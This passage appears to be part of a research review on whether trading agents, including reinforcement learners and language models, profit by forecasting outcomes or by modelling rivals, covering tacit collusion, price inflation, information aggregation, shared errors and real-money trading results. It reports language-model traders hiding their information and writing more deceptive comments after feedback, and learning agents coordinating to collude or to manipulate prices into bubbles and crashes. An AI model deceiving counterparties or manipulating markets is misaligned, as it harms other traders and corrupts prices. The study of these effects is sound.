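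Matching pennies is too simple to offer much of a compromise. If Ana always shows heads, she expects to gain 0.2p − (1 − p) dollars, which is positive only if p is above five-sixths, so she should always show heads above that point and show heads half the time below it. Poker has many more situations, so a player can exploit a rival's mistakes in some of them without taking large risks in the rest. In two-player Texas hold'em, Johanson and his co-authors found strategies that exploited a suspected habit but were much less exploitable than best responses.

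An agent that knows the odds of the outcome has a protection that players of matching pennies lack. If it knows that the challenger has a 60% chance and no rival knows more, it can buy only below 60 cents and hold until the votes are counted. Its rivals can stop offering it good prices, but they can't make it lose money on average. The agent that subtracts two points from every longshot doesn't have this protection.

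### Speculators that learn to hold back

Dou and colleagues' experiments extend Kyle's model from one insider to several. The main version has two, both learning agents. Each period, they find out the new asset's exact value at no cost and choose one of 15 order sizes. The market also includes noise traders and information-insensitive investors. The latter, who could be hedgers or people who trade on price charts, buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above, without trying to find out what this particular asset is worth. The market maker sets a price that limits both its pricing errors and the inventory it holds.

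The agents face a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an asset usually worth $100 is worth $112 this time, and each unit ordered moves the price by 5 cents.

| | Orders | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 80 and 80 | $108.00 | $320 and $320 |
| Both hold back | 60 and 60 | $106.00 | $360 and $360 |
| Only one holds back | 90 and 60 | $107.50 | $405 and $270 |

Two agents that act as a cartel order 60 units each. But if one orders 60, the other can earn more by ordering 90, and if both try to earn more this way, they end up ordering 80 each. The learning agents nonetheless limited their orders. With little noise and many investors who were insensitive to information, their profits were about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level.

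In this setting, punishment kept the orders small. The agents usually traded cautiously, but if the price had moved too far given the last asset's value, both traded aggressively in the next period. Dou and colleagues tested this by adding unexpected noise orders after training. An extra order equal to 0.25% of an agent's usual order caused no reaction on average. Extra orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all caused a similar burst of aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker one in the period after. They also forced one agent to trade more for a single period. It gained at the other's expense, but then aggressive trading broke out and both earned less than usual.

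Each agent learns only which order pays best after which price, and has no concept of punishment or even of a rival. Early in training, large orders pay well because the other agent is still acting at random. As exploration fades, both agents place large orders, profits fall, and the agents lower their estimates of what large orders are worth. Through occasional experiments, they then find that small orders pay better after a period in which the price moved only moderately. Once both agents place small orders in that situation, the price keeps moving moderately and they continue placing small orders. After a big price move, large orders still have the higher estimate, so both agents go back to them for a while. The last price has thus become a crude model of the opponent.

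With a lot of noise, the price reveals too little about the other agent's order for this to work. The agents still held back, but because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a large order earns 5 on average and a small order earns 4. A few unlucky trades could lower the agent's estimate for the large order to 3. The agent then switches to small orders and, with exploration fading, may never discover its mistake. If lucky trades instead raise the estimate to 7, the agent keeps placing large orders and the estimate returns to 5. Bad luck therefore tends to have a more lasting effect than good luck, especially on large orders, because noise affects their profits more.

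When Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade more in the noisy market, it earned more in that period and the other agent did not react. Each agent had therefore been passing up profit by trading too little, and each gained from the other's mistake. Dou and colleagues call this learning flaw "artificial stupidity" and the punishment strategy "artificial intelligence". Profits were furthest above the competitive level when noise was either very low or very high. When there were few information-insensitive investors, only the learning flaw kept orders small, whatever the level of noise.

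### Who pays, and what happens to the price

The agents' gains came from different groups in different markets. The market maker roughly broke even in every case. The amounts below are average profits per period, in the model's own units.

| Information-insensitive investors | Noise (standard deviation) | Two agents together | Insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 0.1 | +108 | −108 | about 0 |
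| Many | 100 | +108 | −88 | −20 |
| Many | 250 | +109 | +16 | −125 |
| Few | 2 | +1.08 | about 0 | −1.08 |

Noise traders were the main losers only when noise was extreme or there were few information-insensitive investors. Most of these losses were the ordinary cost of trading against someone better informed. In the first market, the model's formulas imply that two competing speculators would have earned about 98 together, so holding back added only about 10 to their profits.

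Collusion makes the price less accurate. In the example of the $112 asset, competing agents move the price two-thirds of the way from $100 to the true value, but a cartel moves it only halfway. The colluding agents know exactly what the asset is worth and profit by keeping more of that knowledge out of the price. The price is therefore a worse forecast than either agent could have provided.

The columnist Aaron Brown (2025) argues in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues deny in their own abstract that there was any agreement or intent. His objection is reasonable, particularly for the learning flaw, which Dou and colleagues acknowledge would not count as collusion under an influential earlier definition. But it does not affect the finding that prices became less accurate.

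A more serious doubt is that agents might not have time to learn any of this in a real market. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, which at one trade a second is about eight months to 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues reply that trading firms train their algorithms in simulated markets before using them. But those algorithms would then face rivals they had never traded against, trained in other firms' simulations. Real markets may also have a larger number of informed traders. At low noise, raising the number of agents from four towards nine brought profits closer to the competitive level.

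### Traders who have to pay for information

Holding back can have a different effect when information costs money. Pastushkov (2024), in *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents*, simulated 100 traders who each decide, every period, whether to buy a signal that reveals an asset's next payoff exactly. They also choose to invest 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their wealth when the asset looks worth buying. Investing less helps keep the price down for everyone. The traders see only their own returns and learn with a bandit algorithm, which estimates the value of each action without distinguishing between situations.

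Prices were slightly below the competitive level at every cost of information Pastushkov examined for this effect. Pastushkov calls this pseudo-collusion, meaning that traders follow strategies that are not individually best but raise the group's profits. Traders can't see each other's actions, so they can't punish anyone for deviating. Álvaro Cartea and co-authors found in 2022 that five or more competing market makers eliminated such effects in their model. Pastushkov attributes the different result partly to the order-driven market in the newer model, where all 100 traders can provide liquidity and the seller accepts any price.

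To check whether the traders were passing up profit, Pastushkov looked at those that had mostly settled on one strategy and counted how many had chosen a strategy that was individually best at least half the time.

| Cost of the signal per period | Settled traders using their best strategy |
|---|---|
| Free | 76% |
| 0.02 to 0.08 | 30–36% |
| 2 to 10 | 57–63% |

A trader can also miss its best strategy in ways that help nobody, so these percentages alone are weak evidence of cooperation. The lower prices are better evidence, but the effect is small.

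Letting traders choose how much to invest made prices less accurate when the signal was cheap and more accurate when it was expensive, compared with a version of the market where traders always invested everything. In that version, high costs drove informed traders out of the market. When traders had the choice, those who usually bought the signal learned to invest little whenever they went without it, and they kept enough wealth to go on influencing the price. Dou and colleagues' agents get their information for free, so their experiments can't show any such benefit.

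### When a higher price rewards everyone

Agents can also learn to push a price away from the truth because their reward depends on the price itself. In Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Handshake*, a market maker chooses how strongly the price reacts to purchases and sales, and a market taker chooses how much to trade. Both hold cash and shares. Their reward is the change in the value of their holdings at the current price, and its expected value in each round is

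expected price change × shares held.

Neither agent can hold a negative number of shares, so a higher price benefits both. Foscari and colleagues prove that if each agent keeps adjusting its strategy in the direction that raises its own reward, the pair will, within a finite time, reach strategies that produce persistent overpricing. For example, if purchases and sales are equally likely, but a purchase raises the price by 2% and a sale lowers it by 1%, then after 100 rounds the price would typically be about 60% above what the news alone would justify.

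This game is not zero-sum, because both agents can become richer on paper at once. Prediction markets partly prevent this. Since every Yes share has a matching No share, a higher Yes price cannot raise the combined wealth of all traders, but it can still raise the paper wealth of a few agents that all hold Yes. An agent rewarded for the daily value of its portfolio therefore has a reason to inflate the price, while an agent paid only when the market settles has that reason only if it plans to sell first.

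Goldstein (2026), in a presentation for the European Central Bank's forum on central banking, summarised a follow-up study by the team behind the collusion paper. The team gave speculators a more advanced algorithm that plans ahead. The speculators learned to buy aggressively together, which created a bubble, and then to sell together, which caused a crash. These agents went beyond anticipating orders and manipulated the price.

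### The choice these experiments leave out

None of these agents had to choose between studying the world and studying their rivals. Dou and colleagues compare their agents to the part of a hedge fund that executes trades after a separate research team has valued the asset. Lillo and Macrì's agents have a fixed number of shares to sell and no outcome to forecast. In Foscari and colleagues' model, news is unpredictable. The neural-network market maker that Friedrich and Teichmann trained can learn about the asset only from other people's orders. Pastushkov's traders come closest to having this choice because they can buy information about the asset, but they can't study each other.

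No published experiment appears to make a learning agent divide a limited budget between information about an outcome and information about its rivals. Existing results show that agents that already have a good forecast may learn to use it strategically, but not that agents would neglect to make one.

Kyle's model gives some idea of what to expect. Recall the insider and Dana, the broker who saw the noise traders' orders. Now suppose two agents can each choose to see either the asset's value or the noise traders' orders. Their expected profits in the resulting equilibria are as follows.

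| | Rival learns the value | Rival sees the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Agent learns the value | $236 | $250 |
| Agent sees the orders | $250 | $0 |

An agent does slightly better by studying orders if its rival knows the value, but much better by learning the value if its rival is studying orders, since orders alone are worth nothing. The stable arrangement is for one agent to study the asset and the other the orders. Some research into the outcome would still be profitable, but one of the two agents would have no forecast of its own. That result is fragile, since both agents would prefer to study the asset if seeing the orders cost just $15 more than learning the value.

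## Do people and language models gain by reading other traders?

The reinforcement-learning agents in the previous section could learn about each other only through prices and profits. People and language models already have some idea of how others think. Psychologists can measure theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend, with tests unrelated to markets. Researchers can therefore study its effect on trading separately from the effect of what a trader knows about the outcome. In people, theory of mind seems to help more with predicting prices than with making money. Language models can sometimes exploit other players' habits, but often without accurately predicting what those players will do next.

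### People watching a market with insiders

In *Exploring the Nature of “Trader Intuition”*, Bruguier, Quartz and Bossaerts (2010) showed new participants replays of the orders and trades in an experimental market. People in that market had traded an asset worth between 0 and 50 cents, and in some sessions insiders knew what it would pay. The replay stopped every five seconds, and the new participants guessed whether the price would be higher, lower or the same five seconds later.

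The participants also took two theory-of-mind tests. In one, they watched a film of two triangles and a circle, which most viewers see as a story about bullying, and predicted whether the triangles would move closer together or further apart. In the other, they looked at pictures of people's eyes and chose the word that best described each person's state of mind. *Perception of intentionality in investor attitudes towards financial risks* (Bossaerts, Suzuki and O'Doherty, 2019) reports that skill at predicting prices correlated with scores on the film test (0.35) and the eye test (0.30), but not with scores on a test of mathematics and logic that financial firms typically use.

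A correlation of 0.35 means that film scores account for about 12% of the differences in price prediction. The reported significance levels imply a sample of roughly 30 to 45 people, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.6. The film test resembles the market task, since both involve watching shapes move on a screen and predicting the next five seconds. Attentive people might therefore do well at both without inferring what anyone is thinking. The eye test avoids this problem, but its correlation with price prediction was only borderline significant.

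Brain scans provide some further support. In an experiment in the paper's *Internet Appendix*, 18 other people watched the same markets in a scanner. When the markets included insiders, price movements produced more activity in a brain region that people use to think about others' intentions. However, Bossaerts and colleagues point out that this region also responds when people track hidden causes unrelated to other minds.

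Predicting the next price is order anticipation, and it does not guarantee a profit. Bossaerts and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Brice Corgnet and co-authors in which theory of mind was again associated with better price predictions, but much less with trading success. A 2021 study by Corgnet and co-authors was closer to outcome forecasting, because people tried to infer an asset's value from a market's trading history. General intelligence and social skills both helped, and social skills were especially useful when prices were far from the asset's value. Reading others may therefore improve people's outcome forecasts by helping them judge when to distrust a price.

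Reading other traders might also hurt performance. *In the Mind of the Market* (De Martino, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2013) studied 21 people trading in replayed markets, half of which contained bubbles. Those who were more willing to pay above the asset's value earned less. De Martino and colleagues argue that theory of mind encouraged them to ride the bubbles, but the evidence is indirect and does not show that better mind-readers lost more money. Among the 14 people who took an eye test of mind-reading, higher scores went with a stronger brain signal during bubbles, but that signal did not predict who would overpay.

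### Winning without a good model of the opponent

Researchers can test language models against opponents whose exact rules they know. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had models play hide-and-seek, a version of matching pennies in which the seeker tries to match the opponent's choice and the hider tries not to. Each match lasted 50 rounds, with one point at stake in each. The opponents were programs, some of which followed simple rules, such as repeating a move after a win and switching after a loss. The most sophisticated program in the main tests was designed to infer how the player was learning about it. Because the researchers could calculate the probability of each opponent's next move, they could score a model's predictions separately from its results.

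Better play did not require good predictions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, initially lost about 14 points a match to the most sophisticated program, but roughly broke even after training on examples of good moves. A version that also learned to write out its reasoning about the opponent improved too. But its predictions were poor when Xie and colleagues tested them on six short recorded matches, with a squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 from always predicting 50%. As with one-contract trades, the size of a forecast doesn't matter as long as it leads to the right move.

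Some skill at exploiting opponents was also narrow. A model trained by reinforcement learning won 33 to 38 points a match against the program that repeats winning moves, but only about 1 point against the most sophisticated program. It lost to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, by 9 points a match as seeker and 18 as hider. Xie and colleagues had no comparable results from before the training, so they can't tell how much of the skill came from it.

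GPT-5.4 was better at using information about an opponent than at inferring it. On 54 recorded decisions, it chose the best move 67% of the time when it had to estimate what the opponent expected it to do, and 96% of the time when Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's actual expectation. A simple rule could have turned that information into good moves, so the improvement does not show deep reasoning. In a separate test on 24 matches, GPT-5.4's estimates of the opponent's expectation were less accurate than always guessing 50%.

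Asking a model to describe its opponent before moving had mixed effects. GPT-5.4 gained 9 points a match as hider against the most sophisticated program, but showed no clear gain as seeker. A larger Qwen model scored 27 to 32 points lower against the program that repeats winning moves, although that comparison used older runs whose settings did not fully match.

### Working out what other traders know

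In a market, an agent can also use its rivals' trades to learn about the outcome. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested this by having three language models at a time take turns trading with a logarithmic automated market maker. A contract's payout depended on three yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false. Each model received only some of the facts, but together the three had enough information to determine the payout. Since the facts were invented, no model could gain from knowing more about the world.

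In the three easier versions, each trader knew one fact. In the two easiest, the typical market put the probability of the correct result at nearly 100%. In the third, the contract paid only if all three facts were true. They were, and the typical market put the probability of this result at about 73%.

In the hardest version, trader 1 knew facts 2 and 3, trader 2 knew facts 1 and 3, and trader 3 knew facts 1 and 2. The contract paid only if exactly two of the three facts were true. All three were true, so the contract was worthless. Each trader saw two true facts and initially put the chance of a payout at 50%.

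Rational traders could still find the answer. Trader 1 would have pushed the price to zero if it had seen two false facts, so a price of 50% means it did not. If fact 3 were false, trader 2 could then infer that fact 2 was true, would know the payout for certain, and would move the price to 0 or 100%. When trader 2 instead leaves the price at 50%, trader 3 can infer that fact 3 is true and the contract is worthless. But the typical market stayed at 50%, no better than a coin toss.

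Galanis told some agents to maximise their profit in the current round, and others to maximise it over all rounds and consider how their trades would affect rivals' beliefs. The difference in instructions had no detectable effect on accuracy. The theory predicts that fully rational traders would reach the right price under either instruction, so this result alone does not show that the agents lack strategic ability.

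The agents could post public comments, and they often hid what they knew. They became more candid in rounds 3, 6 and 9, which were the possible final rounds of a market. In a nine-round market, however, every trader could still trade after round 6. Traders 1 and 2 also showed little or no increase in candour on their own last turns, when revealing their information could no longer hurt them. The agents seem to have responded to the round number without planning ahead.

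After running 1,772 markets, Galanis ran 1,728 more in which the agents received a summary of what had affected accuracy and profits in the first set. Neither accuracy nor profits detectably improved, but the agents' comments became more deceptive. The summary described general patterns rather than an agent's own mistakes, so agents might still learn from more specific feedback.

More capable agents earned more, partly at their rivals' expense. Galanis measured capability with a general index of benchmark scores. A trader's profit rose by about £14 for each point of its own score and fell by £11 for each point of the team's average. If one trader's score rises by a point, the average rises by a third of a point, so that trader gains about £10.40 and its two rivals lose about £3.70 each. By this estimate, about 70% of the gain comes from rivals and the rest from the market maker, which pays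 out more when the final price is closer to the truth.

These figures depend heavily on four mixed teams with fixed trading orders. They also don't show how the better models made their profits, since a model could gain by using its own facts better or by reading rivals' trades. The average trader lost £46 of its initial £1,000, so most of these agents would have done better not to trade.

### When other agents' forecasts make the price

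A good valuation can be a bad price forecast. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 language models in a market where the price depended on what the agents themselves predicted:

current price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05.

The asset was worth 60, given its dividends and the interest rate. If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60. If five forecast 300 and one forecasts 60, the price is about 250. An agent that had forecast 60 for that period would earn nothing, because the reward was zero for errors of 7 or more.

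Six copies of Google's Gemini 3 Flash always forecast exactly 60. Six copies of Qwen3-14B extrapolated rising prices and produced bubbles that typically peaked at about 15 times the asset's value. Saxena and colleagues then put one different model among five Qwen agents. The highest possible reward was 1,300 a period.

| Sixth agent | Its average reward | Average reward of each Qwen agent |
|---|---|---|
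| Gemini 3 Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 |

Both newcomers began by forecasting 60 and switched to following the trend when those forecasts failed. In its written explanations, Gemini soon began to consider what the other agents would predict, while GPT-5 Mini moved more gradually from the asset's value to the trend. This is some of the clearest evidence of a language model gaining from modelling its opponents, although written explanations may not reflect how a model reached its forecast.

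Less than half of Gemini's gain came from its rivals. Gemini earned 215 more per period than GPT-5 Mini did in the same position, while the five Qwen agents together earned about 90 less. The market rewarded each agent for its own accuracy, so it was not zero-sum. Gemini may also have had the unfair advantage of already knowing how the market worked. It sometimes cited the price formula, which was not in its instructions, and it could recognise the experiment, which was first published in 2008.

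Reading the other agents did not bring the price closer to the asset's value. Bubbles formed and burst faster in markets that included Gemini than in markets with six Qwen agents. Bubbles appeared in about half of the markets with six different models, even though only two of the six produced them on their own.

### Holding out for a better price

Trying to outwit other traders can also prevent deals that would benefit both sides. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) gave 11 buyers and 11 sellers private limits on what they could profitably pay or accept. The traders used standing offers, similar to an order book. Supply and demand would balance at $2.00, with six trades. Here is how the fifth and last round compared with a classic 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith.

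| Traders | Trades | Typical distance from $2.00 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 28.1% | 72% |
| People (1962) | 6 | 3.5% | – |

GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers by one cent at a time to avoid giving too much away. As a result, many failed to close deals and ended up with nothing. The smallest model came closest to the human result. Struski and colleagues compared the average of ten runs for each model with a single session of human traders, so the size of the gap between models and humans is uncertain. They also did not measure how well the agents predicted each other's offers.

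### Would newer models do better?

Galanis repeated the experiment in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models found the right price more often than the earlier ones in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, where 17% of markets ended within 10 points of the truth, compared with 19% for the earlier models. When they failed, the newer models more often stayed near 50%, whereas the earlier ones had often ended up confidently wrong.

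These three are the most capable models in any of the experiments here, but their developers have since released stronger ones, which may not fail in the same way. The hardest version was a disguised form of a well-known logic puzzle in which people can see everyone's hat except their own. Galanis found that the earlier models could describe the puzzle fairly accurately when asked, but none seemed to recognise it while trading. A newer model that did recognise it might improve abruptly. However, the results for GPT-5.4 and its smaller version show that greater capability does not guarantee better markets.

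### When agents make the same mistakes

Agents built on the same model tend to be wrong about the same things. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation between any two agents' errors averaged 0.70. The number of independent forecasters to which N such agents are equivalent is

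N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation).

Ten agents provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones, and adding more copies cannot raise that figure above 1.43. The ten-agent market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for a single agent. Using models from different families reduced the correlation between agents to 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

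Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimization, which trains a model to give answers that raters prefer. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. Their questions came from a test of common misconceptions, so their results may overstate how often models err together on real forecasts.

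The profit formula for buying p − q contracts shows how shared errors affect traders' profits. Suppose the market price is the average forecast of ten agents, each typically off by 10 points. Part of each error may be common to all ten, and the rest independent. At a fixed price, another trader's expected profit per event would be as follows.

| Trader | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.7 |
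|---|---|---|
| An eleventh agent built on the same model | 0.10 cents | 0.03 cents |
| An outsider who knows only the shared error | 0 | 0.70 cents |
| An outsider who knows the true probabilities | 0.10 cents | 0.73 cents |

The eleventh agent has little to gain because its forecast contains the same mistake as the price. An outsider who knows about that mistake can earn almost as much as one who knows the true probabilities. This kind of bias correction becomes more valuable as similar agents fill the market.

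By running the same model, the outsider could learn what the agents are likely to forecast, but not where they are wrong. To find their errors, the outsider needs a record of how similar forecasts turned out, or information that the model lacks. Begin and colleagues did not test this kind of trader. They added agents instructed to bet against the truth, but those agents were trying to mislead the market rather than profit from its mistakes.

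Shared behaviour can also make a price more accurate. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) replaced random traders with language models in a simulated market. The more language models there were, the more closely the price followed the asset's value. When every trader except the market maker was a language model, the average gap between price and value was $1.33 to $2.10 for an asset worth $90 to $120. However, Ross and colleagues had shown the agents a fair-value estimate, so the agents only had to trade on it. This result is compatible with Begin and colleagues' result, because agents that act alike make the price more accurate when their shared information is right.

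Ross and colleagues then added commentary to every agent's instructions, claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling the agents to use a lower figure. When only language models traded, the price was now five to seven times further from the true value than when only random traders did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time. Some of these errors came from following instructions rather than from bad judgement, but an outsider who knew the commentary was false could still have bought the asset from these agents for less than its true value.

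More capable models may also behave more alike. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and value. The remaining parts were more similar between pairs of more capable models, and having the same developer made no clear difference. This result is tentative because seven models make only 21 overlapping pairs. If the pattern holds, using agents from several companies could protect a market less against shared errors as the models improve.

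## Are the best forecasters the ones who make money in real markets?

Forecasting skill and profit are only loosely related in real markets. Most of the profit on the exchanges that researchers have studied goes to traders who post offers and wait, and it is often unclear whether they forecast outcomes any better than the people they trade with. Language models have mostly lost money in live trading, even when they picked winners fairly often. Researchers knew what the asset was worth in many of the earlier experiments, but on a real exchange they see only prices, trades and results, and have to work out from these how traders made their profits.

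### Picking winners at a loss

In 2026 Joshua Della Vedova analysed 222 million prediction market trades. According to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, a summary of the research, retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money. Automated traders, the only group to make a profit, picked it 49.9% of the time and earned $133 million.

This is possible because a win rate doesn't account for the price paid. A trader who buys contracts at 85 cents and is right 80% of the time loses an average of 5 cents per contract, while one who buys at 45 cents and is right half the time gains 5 cents. Della Vedova also found that no type of trader beat the accuracy that prices implied. This suggests that the retail traders had no edge, although Gu and colleagues cite the study as an example of forecasters who beat the market and still lost money.

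On average, bots opened their positions more than eight days before a contract resolved, and casual traders opened theirs about three days before. Della Vedova attributes roughly 70% of the bots' advantage to this timing and the rest to better execution, such as posting offers instead of accepting them.

But early buyers, like anyone who holds a bet to the outcome, can expect a profit only if the price is wrong and they pick the right side, or if somebody sells to them at a discount.

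Early prices seem to be somewhat wrong. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with results for 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Long before resolution, prices were typically too close to 50 cents, especially in politics. By Le's estimate, a political contract that cost 70 cents a week before resolution was worth about 83 cents. A bot could profit by buying such favourites early, but it would be right more than half the time. Della Vedova's bots were not right that often, so this bias is probably not their main source of profit. They clearly got better prices, but it is unclear whether they also estimated probabilities more accurately.

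### Posting offers and waiting

Posting an offer and waiting for someone to accept it can be worth a few cents a contract. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a framework for testing trading agents on past markets, charges its agents fees using a version of Kalshi's formula. Takers, who accept standing offers, pay 7% of p(1 − p), where p is again the price. Makers, who post those offers, pay a quarter of that.

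Suppose a contract has a 50% chance of paying $1, the best offer to buy is 48 cents and the best offer to sell is 50 cents. A taker who buys at 50 cents pays a fee of 1.75 cents and expects to lose that amount. A maker with the same forecast who offers 48 cents and finds a seller pays a fee of 0.44 cents and expects to gain about 1.6 cents. But the maker's gain disappears if the people who sell at 48 cents tend to know that the contract is worth less.

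Makers, the traders who post offers, tend to win in practice. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, studied 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. Successful traders posted offers at prices that proved favorable once the results were known, while unsuccessful traders accepted other people's offers. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Traders' performance persisted modestly from month to month, but Akey and colleagues caution that this may reflect sample selection rather than skill.

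*Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) examines about a day of trading in Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin would rise or fall over five minutes. Makers gained $45,300, even though they received no rebates, while retail traders lost $66,700. The persistent makers earned 91.4% of their profit when contracts settled and the rest from buying and selling beforehand.

Profit at settlement need not come from better forecasting. A maker who pays 48 cents for a contract worth 50 and holds it earns 2 cents on average at settlement, without having any view on Bitcoin. A maker with a faster feed of Bitcoin prices would also profit at settlement. These makers traded more patiently and at better prices, and they may also have estimated probabilities better.

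Makers also profit from other people's biases. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, used 41.6 million Kalshi trades to measure how much informed traders move prices. Makers earned twice as much per contract in "single-name" markets as in broad-based ones, even though informed traders moved prices more there, which should make those markets riskier for makers. Bartlett attributes this to traders buying too much Yes in markets that usually settle No, which earns makers enough to offset their losses to informed traders. This is bias correction, but a maker could profit from it without knowing that the bias exists, just by selling Yes to whoever wants it.

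### Traders who knew more

Some winners probably did have more accurate probabilities. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts describes a study he and Moran Ofir did of all Polymarket contracts from February 2024 to February 2026. They found more than 210,000 suspicious bets, which won nearly 70% of the time and earned an estimated $143 million. Mitts believes a considerable amount of trading relies on inside information. The strength of this evidence depends on how they chose the bets, because a screen that favours profitable bets would produce a high win rate by itself.

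Akey and colleagues examined the most successful accounts and concluded that insider trading was unlikely to explain the largest winners. Both findings could be right if most insiders make only a few bets.

The number of losers is much less informative. After the November 2026 elections, CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* described an analysis in which more than half of Polymarket accounts had lost money on the midterms. When a few large accounts trade with many small ones, most accounts can lose because the small traders favoured the losing side. The winners could have had more accurate probability estimates, better prices, more patient orders or good luck.

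### Trading election models against the market

Researchers can also use trading profit to compare forecasts. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, did this with data from Kalshi for the last month of the 2024 US election campaign. They calculated what a trader would have earned by buying one contract a day in each race, on whichever side a poll-based model gave a higher probability than Kalshi's price did. The results for FiveThirtyEight's model, before fees, were as follows.

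| Contests | Money traded on Kalshi | Kalshi's Brier score | Model's Brier score | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National presidential race | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.252 | −92 cents |
| 56 state and district presidential contests | $47.5 million | 0.041 | 0.053 | −8 cents |
| 19 Senate races | $10.1 million | 0.090 | 0.094 | +5 cents |
| 24 House districts | $0.2 million | 0.241 | 0.192 | +58 cents |

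Traders who followed the other two models in the national race would have lost 92% and 100% of their stakes. Kalshi's prices were also more accurate than all three models, so in this case profit and accuracy agree. But the national result rests on a single outcome. The models nearly always gave Donald Trump a lower chance than Kalshi did, so traders who followed them would have kept betting on Kamala Harris. If she had won, the same trades would have more than doubled their money. The battleground states add little independent evidence, since Trump won all seven.

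The House results suggest the opposite, but Kalshi's district contracts traded for only six days. Crane and Strumpf suggest that these small markets gave traders too little incentive to correct prices, but they acknowledge that the sample is too small to rule out a bad week.

The same test makes Polymarket look better than Kalshi. A trader who believed Polymarket's prices would have made 73 cents per dollar on Kalshi's national market, because Polymarket's price for Trump was 2.4 cents higher on average. One trader reportedly built a Trump position of more than $30 million on Polymarket during this period, which may have contributed to the gap.

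Kalshi users with more than 5,000 trades had the highest returns and put 64% of their money in the main contracts on Trump. People who traded only once had the lowest returns and put 73% on Harris. We can't tell from one election whether the first group estimated the probabilities better or was lucky. Among users with more than 100 trades, most of the money came from people who held positions on both sides of a contract. The prices they paid turned out to be fair on average, which does not suggest a large forecasting advantage.

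The markets' lead over the models was less consistent in 2026. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis of the midterms, which found that the markets did no better than election forecasts for most of the race. They did better near Election Day, when forecasts and polls had become stale.

### Six language models with $10,000 each

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, its own positions and its recent results, and could search the web before trading. From 9 February, the models could also trade real money on Polymarket.

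| Model | Kalshi return | Settled positions won, Kalshi | Polymarket return | Settled positions won, Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 30.9% | −0.1% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | −20.0% | 51.9% | −1.9% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 48.0% | −0.4% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 41.0% | −2.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 28.8% | −1.8% | 14.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0% | No trades |

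Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy was the main reason some models did better than others. On Kalshi, win rate and return had a rank correlation of about 0.66, but with six models that could easily arise by chance. Like Della Vedova's, these win rates also don't account for the price paid for each position. On Polymarket, Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions and still lost money, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and almost broke even.

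Trading costs explain part of the losses. The models could not post an offer and wait, so they always traded at the less favourable price, and the gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents. A model that buys at 50 cents and sells at 48 loses about 5.5 cents after Kalshi's taker fee on both trades, or 11% of its stake, even if the market hasn't moved. The models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early, and most models lost money on these exits on average.

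Market choice also mattered. Weather dominated the Kalshi markets on offer and made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions. In Le's data, which end in December 2025, weather contracts priced at 75 cents were worth about 69 cents, while political contracts at the same price were worth about 89. A trader who knew only these two figures could have profited by selling weather favourites and buying political ones, as long as the biases persisted and costs were smaller than the gaps. None of the six models made money from weather biases on balance, although Zhang and colleagues did not test whether they tried.

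Losses on Polymarket were much smaller, averaging 1.1%. The models may have selected better markets there because they could search the whole exchange. They also traded less, making 481 trades in four weeks compared with 2,916 on Kalshi in eight. The reported comparison exaggerates the difference in returns. Zhang and colleagues put the average Kalshi return over the same four weeks at −22.6%, but their account values imply that the Kalshi accounts lost only about 12% between 14 February and 9 March.

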